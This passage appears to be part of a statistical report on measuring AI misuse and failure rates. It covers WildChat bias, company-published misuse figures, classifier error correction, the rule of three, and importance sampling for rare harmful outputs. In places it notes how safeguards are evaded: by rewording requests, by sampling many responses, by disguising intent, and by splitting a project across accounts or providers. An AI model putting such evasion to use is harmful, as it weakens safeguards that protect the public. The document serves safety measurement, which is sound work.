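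The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, thought that people who agreed to share their chats might avoid sensitive subjects, while Zhao and colleagues expected anonymity to bring in more toxic material. Both could be right if users were willing to share sexual fiction anonymously but not their medical and family problems.

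Some errors were also much larger than the average of 2.44. In an analysis that included two more models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 percent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A failure forecast at 10 per 100,000 could therefore occur as rarely as once or as often as 100 times per 100,000. The errors were about 37 times as large in six categories involving tool use or longer tasks. Few WildChat conversations involve such work. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consist of a single greeting.

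WildChat may be more useful for comparing models, as Brecher thought volunteer surveys were for comparing groups. Sheahan and Carroll gave the same 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Because every model received the same prompts, differences between their users could not affect the ranking. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

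This agreement does not show that WildChat can measure dangerous behaviour. As Sheahan and Carroll point out, both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or refusing at the wrong times. A model that does well on short chats could still do badly on long tasks, and this would hardly affect its place in the WildChat ranking.

Newer data from the same source may not be better. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) examines a later release of WildChat that runs to July 2025 and finds huge spikes in daily conversations towards the end. Much of this activity did not look like conversation, so the study avoids most of it by using only chats from before September 2024.

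### Traffic left out of the study

Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business and API traffic, conversations from OpenAI's own employees and from people who had opted out of sharing their data, and every conversation with a model outside the Thinking series. Their check after release left out the same conversations. The average error of 1.75 therefore shows how well they predicted failures in the traffic they included, and it would be the same however badly the models behaved in the rest.

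The effect on the overall rate depends on how much traffic is missing and how much its failure rate differs. Suppose 30 percent of all replies fall outside the frame. If those replies fail three times as often as the others, the true overall rate is 1.6 times the reported one. If they fail a third as often, it is 0.8 times the reported one. For the true rate to be ten times the reported one, the missing replies would have to fail 31 times as often. That is unlikely for everyday faults such as overstating certainty, but easier to imagine for deliberate misuse, if people with bad intentions do avoid the sampled traffic.

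The researchers separately studied one kind of traffic they had excluded. They took about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and used another model to simulate the files and websites that the new model would have encountered. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this simulation, its failure rates were close to those in real use. But OpenAI's employees are not typical programmers, and OpenAI cautions that such results do not directly measure safety among outside users.

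GPT-5.4's real rates also cover only two weeks in March 2026. For the earlier models, Williams and colleagues found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions after release. A difference between two models measured in different months may therefore be due as much to the timing as to the models.

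## Misuse rates that AI companies publish from their own traffic

OpenAI's forecasting study counted what its models did wrong. AI companies also publish rates for what their users do, but many recent rates cover people in distress, or requests on sensitive subjects from users who may have meant no harm.

The distress rates in the table below come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was undermining users' judgement. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 and a report in Fortune (2026) estimate how often the model's safeguards step in. The last row comes from a search for biological weapons requests in contractors' chats, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters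 off* (2026).

| What the company counted | Rate | Unit | Traffic and period | Ill intent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week | ChatGPT, 2025 | No |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users active in a week | ChatGPT, 2025 | No |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week | ChatGPT, 2025 | No |
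| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations | Consumer Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | No |
| Requests that Fable 5's safeguards passed to a less capable model | Under 5% | Sessions | Fable 5, June 2026 | Sometimes |
| Requests affected by limits on developing advanced language models | About 0.03% | "Traffic" | Fable 5, June 2026 | Sometimes |
| Possible help with biological weapons, leaving out staff and red-teamers | 62 transcripts | 133 million exchanges | Contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | None clear |

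### Distress and distorted judgement

OpenAI's rates measure only the distress that people put into words. A man who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only for recipes is counted in the other 99.85 percent. The three rates overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign, so the share of users who show any of them is between 0.15 and 0.37 percent. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people.

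OpenAI also gives rates per message, including 0.05 percent for suicide. That rate includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the rate of 0.15 percent of users requires explicit signs of planning or intent. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change.

Anthropic's study is closer to a conventional survey. Sharma and colleagues took a random sample of one week's consumer conversations. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential harm: distorting a user's view of reality, making moral judgements for the user, and taking over personal decisions. "Severe" distortion of reality includes confirming a user's belief in a government plot, but also making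 up information.

The screening step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the researchers thought a model should not empower such users. The 0.076 percent rate therefore excludes misuse and measures potential harm to users. Signs that a distortion had actually occurred appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues think this second rate is probably a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

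To convey the scale, they apply the 0.076 percent rate to an imaginary chatbot with 100 million daily conversations and get 76,000 severe cases a day. This estimate assumes that the chatbot has the same mix of conversations as Claude, where software development makes up about 40 percent of use. Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in fewer than 1 percent of software conversations but in about 8 percent of those about relationships and lifestyle. If a fifth of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate of moderate or severe cases would rise by at least 1.4 percentage points, even if the chatbot behaved as before.

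The study also found that such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers based this comparison on conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback, which is a convenience sample. They list a change in who gives feedback as one possible explanation for the increase.

### Requests that trigger a safeguard

Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and would sometimes affect harmless requests. At launch the classifiers flagged most questions about biology and chemistry, so a patient's question about her blood test could trigger one.

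Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows how much such a rate depends on which requests the company chooses to flag. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, and the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model fell by about 85 percent in its tests. Anyone who counted those requests as misuse would have recorded a steep drop in biological misuse, even though users were asking for the same things. The classifier still flags ordinary professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development.

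The 0.03 percent reported in Fortune is Anthropic's estimate of the share of traffic affected by limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. Many people develop such models for a living, so the affected traffic isn't necessarily misuse. "Traffic" could mean requests, sessions or the amount of text, and the rate would differ for each.

The contractors' chats are the closest thing here to a measurement of misuse. For eleven months, an internal setting switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for about 50,000 people who chatted with its models to provide feedback. When Anthropic found the mistake, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message they sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations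 could have had both good and bad uses.

That is about one unexplained transcript for every two million exchanges. This rate is reassuring about these contractors, but people doing paid work for a vendor poorly represent the public. Anthropic also thought that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors before April 2026. Such a person's transcripts would look much like an honest red-teamer's, and staff read only 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. Reading the flagged transcripts also doesn't reveal what Sonnet 5 missed.

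### Bans, reports and case studies

Companies also publish large counts of enforcement actions. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. This eightfold rise could come from more misuse, more users, a better detector or a wave of automatic sign-ups. Anthropic can also ban people for using Claude from an unsupported country, even if they made no harmful requests. One spammer may lose a thousand accounts, so dividing bans by total accounts would not give the share of people who misuse Claude.

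Users who appeal their bans are also a self-selected sample. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000. The share of bans that were mistakes is 0.4 percent if everyone wrongly banned appealed and won, and 11 percent, or about 1.2 million bans, if the appealed bans were typical of all bans. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, because an honest customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer with spare accounts, but some honest customers will have gone elsewhere instead of appealing.

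Comparing two companies' counts is also unreliable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, while OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597. OpenAI's count is more than eight times as high, but its products have more users, and the two companies may look for different things. About 84 percent of Anthropic's reports came from matching uploaded files against known illegal images, a method that cannot detect new images or written requests.

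Threat reports describe individual cases in much more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including state-sponsored hacking and fake dating apps. Anthropic says these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The report gives influence operations about 40 pages and scams and fraud about four, but these page counts don't show how common each kind of misuse is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is also a set of case studies, such as Operation "Date Bait".

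A misuse rate requires a numerator that includes every case, or a known share of them, and a denominator from the same traffic. Threat reports provide neither. Scripps News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024. A network might be one person or several hundred, and OpenAI cannot know how many it missed. If the next total is 80, misuse may have doubled, or OpenAI may have hired more investigators. The reports do show that particular kinds of misuse happen, which is also what red-teamers want to show with a successful attack.

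### How classifier error swamps a small rate

All the rates in the table depend on automated classifiers, because nobody can read millions of conversations. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of misuse cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent conversations that it doesn't flag.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve misuse, and that a classifier catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It will flag 90 real cases and about 500 innocent conversations. The measured rate is then 0.59 percent, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1 percent, and 85 percent of the flagged conversations are innocent.

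| True misuse rate | Measured rate | Share of flagged conversations that are misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.40% | 65% |
| 10% | 9.45% | 95% |

The errors also hide trends. When the true rate rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, the measured rate rises by only about 16 percent.

An error rate of 0.5 percent is good by current standards. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests HERALD, a new detector of harmful prompts, on seven sets of harmless ones. HERALD wrongly flagged an average of 1.1 to 1.4 percent of them, depending on the language model it was built on. If 0.1 percent of real prompts were harmful, its false alarms would outnumber the real cases by more than ten to one. In the tests, HERALD flagged no prompts about programming or school mathematics, but it flagged 2.9 to 6.1 percent of those from Alpaca,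 a collection of general instructions. A coding assistant and a general chatbot could therefore have very different measured misuse rates even if nobody misused either.

The classifiers behind OpenAI's figures must produce far fewer false alarms than this. The measured rate includes false alarms, so a rate of 0.01 percent of messages for psychosis or mania means that the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about 0.01 percent of ordinary messages. If it wrongly flagged 0.005 percent, false alarms would still make up half the figure. OpenAI acknowledges the difficulty in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for such a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

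False alarms inflate rates per user more than rates per message. Real cases tend to cluster, with one troubled person sending many messages, while random mistakes fall on a different user nearly every time. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 100,000, at random, and the average user sends 50 messages a week. About 0.05 percent of users will have an innocent message flagged in any week, which would account for most of OpenAI's 0.07 percent of users. The same mistakes would make up only a tenth of its 0.01 percent of messages.

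### Correcting the measured rate

A company that knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity can correct for these errors. The equation for a red-teaming judge's mistakes also describes a classifier's, and solving it for the true rate gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the numerator is 0.005895 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.000895, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.995 − 1, or 0.895. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives 0.001, the true rate of 0.1 percent.

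The correction works here only because the specificity in this example is known exactly. If the company assumed a specificity of 99.6 percent instead of 99.5, it would get a corrected rate of 0.21 percent, about twice the true rate. If it assumed 99.4 percent, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. A mistake about sensitivity changes the result much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 80 percent instead of 90 gives a corrected rate of 0.11 percent.

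Measuring specificity that precisely requires people to label a very large number of conversations. If they check 10,000 innocent conversations and the classifier wrongly flagged 50, the error rate is uncertain by about 0.14 percentage points either way due to chance, which is more than the misuse rate itself. The corrected estimate could be anything up to about 0.25 percent. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.01 points would require checking about 1.9 million innocent conversations.

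The formula also assumes that the classifier does as well on real traffic as on the test set. HERALD's results suggest that this assumption can fail badly, because its specificity on programming prompts would be useless for correcting a rate among general instructions. If a classifier flags conversations with and without misuse equally often, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula's denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

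Outsiders can seldom attempt the calculation. OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity with its October 2025 rates. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of Opus 4.5's grades fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a classifier that graded every moderate case as severe would still score 100 percent on that measure. They also report that their screening step kept almost 90 percent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the final rates leave out some real cases that never reached Opus 4.5.

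### Misuse that company logs miss

Even a perfect classifier can miss misuse that extends over many conversations if it is given only one at a time. Sharma and colleagues worked from single transcripts because of privacy restrictions. rud.is (2026), a blog that discusses Anthropic's August risk report, explains that the individual requests in a hacking campaign or a bioweapons project may all look harmless. If someone spreads such a project over 200 conversations and ten accounts, a count of harmful conversations may include none of them. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or higher capability for 30 days, partly to catch attacks of this kind. This should help more with a project that lasts a week than with one that lasts a year.

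Anthropic also cannot see the parts of a project that someone carries out elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Many of the networks in OpenAI's October 2025 report also used Claude or the Chinese model DeepSeek. Each company might then receive only a few unremarkable requests and have no reason to count any of them as misuse.

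Disguised misuse is harder to deal with because the text may contain no evidence of intent. OpenAI's example is a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw. A security engineer needs one to check that a repair has worked, but a criminal could make the same request. GPT-5.5 flags the request when it comes from an ordinary user, while OpenAI offers verified professionals a more permissive version. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biology look like ordinary research.

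Misusers who disguise their requests resemble the unfaithful wives who would not admit an affair even on a sealed form. They also make the correction for classifier error unreliable, because a company measures sensitivity on misuse that somebody has already recognised, and the resulting error doesn't show in the calculation. Suppose the true misuse rate is 0.2 percent, and half of the misusers disguise their requests well enough to escape detection entirely. If the classifier catches 90 percent of the obvious cases, the company will calculate a corrected rate of about 0.1 percent.

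People with suitable hardware can also avoid the companies altogether by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and running it themselves. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры массово бойкотируют ChatGPT, Claude и Gemini*, reported on a Russian security news site that hackers were boycotting ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini en masse. The boycott is not complete, since Anthropic's September report includes criminals who were still using Claude. But if half of a company's misusers did move to models they run themselves, its misuse rate would roughly halve while the total amount of misuse stayed the same. A company that had tightened its safeguards could mistake that drop for evidence that they had reduced misuse.

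### Privacy, secrecy and outside checks

Usage data would help governments decide which harms deserve attention. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) complained that AI companies let researchers attack their products but told researchers nothing about how people used those products. Companies have since published more usage data, including aggregated statistics on ChatGPT from OpenAI's Signals programme. But "there is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations, but no outside platform can draw a random sample of a company's traffic without the company's help.

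Anthropic tried giving that help in a pilot in the spring of 2026. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and totals. They could publish their findings even if these embarrassed Anthropic.

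Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. But the privacy safeguards made the data worse for measuring misuse, because the system drops any category with too few users or conversations. A type of misuse that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear only two or three times in a sample of 250,000, so the system would probably drop it.

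Mistakes are also hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. It also warns that the tool tends to "assume the worst", for example by describing legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". It adds that the tool's open-ended categories cannot support strong claims about how common harms are.

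The pilot left out business customers and traffic from other companies' software. Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards, which covered between 3 and 4.3 percent of the conversations in each study. This is a sensible precaution against teaching others to do the same, but the share of conversations affected is many times larger than a misuse rate of 0.1 percent. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive, and has not yet decided whether it can expand it.

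Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Usage data can reveal customers' plans or help a competitor, and a company that searches hard for misuse will report more of it than one that barely looks. These are decent arguments against releasing conversations, but weaker ones against publishing the number of active accounts beside the number of bans, or the share of traffic that a study left out, since neither figure identifies a user. Publishing a classifier's sensitivity for each type of misuse could show attackers which types are most likely to go undetected, but a company could give those figures to an outside auditor in confidence. The auditor could then check the correction without reading anybody's chats, if the company had tested the classifier on a fair sample of them.

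## Harms too rare for a simple random sample

Even a company with a complete record of its traffic and a classifier that makes no mistakes can learn little about a very rare failure from a random sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has about a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000) of containing at least one such failure, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of them daily.

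### What it means to find nothing

Suppose testers check n independent cases and find no failures. The true rate could be zero, or it could be low enough for the testers to have missed every failure by luck. If the true rate is p, each case avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which so clean a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

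(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the solution to this equation as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. A million clean conversations give an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the rate in the example above. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million clean conversations.

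Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody saw during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators prefer it to rates based on spontaneous reports from patients and doctors. Those reports cover an unknown share of cases, as do AI companies' threat reports. The rule can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate and the true rate may be far lower.

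*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters just as much for AI. If a judge recognises only half of a model's failures and finds none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 6/n instead of 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests of language models. No failures in 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, gives an upper bound of 0.57 percent. No failures in 2,100 prompts gives 0.14 percent. Kaur also calculates how often a test would find nothing even though the model does fail at a given rate:

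| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01 percent, because a model with the lower rate would show no failures on that many prompts about 95 percent of the time.

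These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's approximate correction, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.57 percent to about 2 percent.

Here too, the rate depends on whether one counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, which would put the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate per response.

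Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard than the rule of three when they searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. They wanted a bound that would hold for up to ten unknown kinds at once, and they assumed that their automated audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. This gave a threshold of about 0.003 percent, nearly seven times the rule of three's 3/n. The audit found nothing new, but a failure just below the threshold could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million replies. The only evidence that the audit notices new problems is one earlier case, calculator hacking, which it would have caught before GPT-5.1's release.

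### From test prompts to real traffic

When a test finds no failures, the upper bound it gives on the failure rate applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Kaur points out that it doesn't limit the failure rate in real traffic unless there is some reason to think that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to every medical question in Swahili but to nothing else, and the test contains no such questions. The model would pass no matter how many more prompts of the same kinds the testers added.

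To measure how much test prompts differ from real user queries, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench (a similar set of 400 prompts) with 9,089 queries chosen at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the public collection of real chats. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words the texts shared and by a neural network's representation of their meaning. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, but their average similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

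That gap is not surprising, since recipes in a collection would also resemble each other more than they resembled general traffic. In a more informative comparison, which measured the distance between whole collections, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. Adding a second benchmark therefore does not make the tests noticeably more like ordinary traffic.

But ordinary queries do not represent what real attackers send. Kaur notes that an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from everyday use and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

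### What one failure proves

A single confirmed failure proves that a model can fail in that way, a possibility no number of clean tests can rule out, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails. Kaur illustrates this by asking how much a result on 520 prompts should shift someone's belief between two possible failure rates, one twice the other.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
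|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Favours 0.5% by a factor of 14 | Favours 0.5% by a factor of 7 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Favours 0.05% by a factor of 1.3 | Favours 0.1% by a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.001% or 0.0005% | Favours neither | Favours 0.001% by a factor of 2 |

Kaur concludes that for common failures, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but both results in the first row are evidence for the lower rate. A model that failed 1 percent of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so seeing only one failure is mildly reassuring. For very rare failures, a clean result is almost no evidence either way, and a single failure only doubles the odds of the higher rate.

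Repeated tries make it easier to find a first failure, as the fifty tries per request did with Llama 2. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For the other four models, that share ranged from 17.9 to 99.5 percent.

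The automated judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would report at least one failure for 63 percent of requests, even if the model never failed. The judge cannot have erred that often with the model that scored 17.9 percent, but it may make more mistakes with some models than with others.

### Oversampling with known chances

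A company can find more of a chatbot's rare failures by sampling more heavily from the conversations where they are likely, and it can still estimate the overall failure rate if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. Suppose a classifier flags 1 percent of the chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot fails in 2 percent of the flagged conversations and 0.001 percent of the rest. The company draws 5,000 conversations at random from each group.

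| | Share of traffic | Share of sample | Weight | Failures expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.05 |

About 1 percent of the sample fails, which is nearly 48 times the true rate. The weights in the table, calculated like survey weights, correct for this. The 100 flagged failures then count as 2, and the 0.05 failures expected in the other group count as about 0.1. Dividing the total of 2.1 by 10,000 gives the true rate, 21 per 100,000.

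A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about two failures on average, and 12 percent of such samples would contain none. The typical chance error would be about 14 per 100,000, compared with about 5 for the half-and-half sample. A simple random sample would need about 90,000 conversations to get its chance error that low.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the traffic that the classifier did not flag. The company will usually find no failures among the 5,000 unflagged conversations it samples and will estimate an overall rate of 20 per 100,000. But by the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged conversations could be as high as 60 per 100,000, which would bring the overall rate to about 80. The company could reduce this uncertainty by sampling more unflagged conversations. If it sampled none, it could not count any disguised misuse that its classifier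 misses.

The weights work here because the company set the chances of selection itself, as the organisers of the 1992 sex survey did when they added extra Black and Hispanic respondents. Researchers who weight volunteers have to guess those chances. OpenAI's challenging prompts also oversample failures, but nobody set a known chance of selection for each prompt, so weights cannot turn their failure rates into rates for real traffic.

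*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the image-sharing company Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for more than a year. Pinterest uses it to estimate what share of users' views go to images and videos that break its rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from a model. Every item, even one without a score, has at least a small chance of selection. A separate language model then decides whether each selected item breaks the rules, and the item counts toward the estimate in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

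The risk score affects only which items are selected, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Favouring risky items more strongly finds more violations, but it also makes the weights more uneven, which lowers the effective sample size. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend favouring risky items only as much as needed to find enough violations.

Even with oversampling, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimate of a small rate. In the chatbot example, a judge that wrongly counted 0.1 percent of harmless conversations as failures would produce about five false alarms in the unflagged group. With a weight of 1.98 each, they would add about 100 per 100,000 to the estimate, nearly five times the true rate. But the judge would report only about 110 failures in total, so people could read them all. When its estimate moves sharply, Pinterest sends the violations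 that most influenced the result to specialists before accepting the change.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses the same kind of correction but can give each case its own weight, equal to the case's chance of appearing in reality divided by its chance of appearing in the sample. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that an ideal sample would contain only failures, but drawing one would require knowing in advance which cases fail.

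Angell and colleagues apply this to a model's replies to estimate how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to each request. They make an altered copy of the model that refuses less often, collect the copy's replies, and weight each reply by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. They can calculate these weights because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply.

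Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's rate is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 replies, the original would have a 95 percent chance of giving no harmful answers, while the copy would give about 100 to base the estimate on.

Angell and colleagues tested the method by comparing its estimates with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 replies from the original model. They report that the estimates matched this share with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for two faults that arise without a harmful request, flattering the user and making things up. The reduction in replies was largest where the fault was rarest.

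The comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures. If a model gives 10 harmful answers in 10,000 replies, the true rate could be from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance of seeing no harmful answers in 10,000 replies. Angell and colleagues left requests with no observed harmful answers out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with 10,000 replies.

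The exact wording of a request also mattered a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent with the most successful rewording. An estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts the failure rate when other people ask for the same thing in different words. To get a failure rate for real traffic, a company would have to average such estimates over a fair sample of actual requests, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's internals, so most outsiders could not use it on a commercial chatbot.

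Other researchers have used importance sampling to search for rare inputs instead of rare replies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small models would produce a particular output. They found that importance sampling beat both simple random sampling and a method that extrapolates from the models' internal scores.

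*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated the probability as zero. The extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice of method should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. Someone checking for a catastrophe may prefer an overestimate, but someone with few staff to investigate alarms may not.

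### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling deliberately produces failures, which could be dangerous if they are severe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to predict failures that nobody has yet seen. An ordinary test records only whether a model's reply to each request was harmful. Jones and colleagues calculate how likely a harmful reply was, so a request that the model refused can still count as a near miss.

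Jones and colleagues then rank the requests by this probability. In a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest is roughly a one-in-1,000 request, and the tenth riskiest is roughly a one-in-100 request. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare the requests are. The points often lie close to a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the score of a one-in-100,000 request, then convert that score back into a probability.

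They tested this on Anthropic's Claude models with computer-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest request were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

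The method assumes that the test requests and real requests come from the same population, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues did not forecast for a population more than a thousand times the size of the test or study attackers who change their approach when a model refuses.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts from WildChat that classifiers had marked as toxic. For each of eleven models, they forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. All eleven forecasts were too low. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

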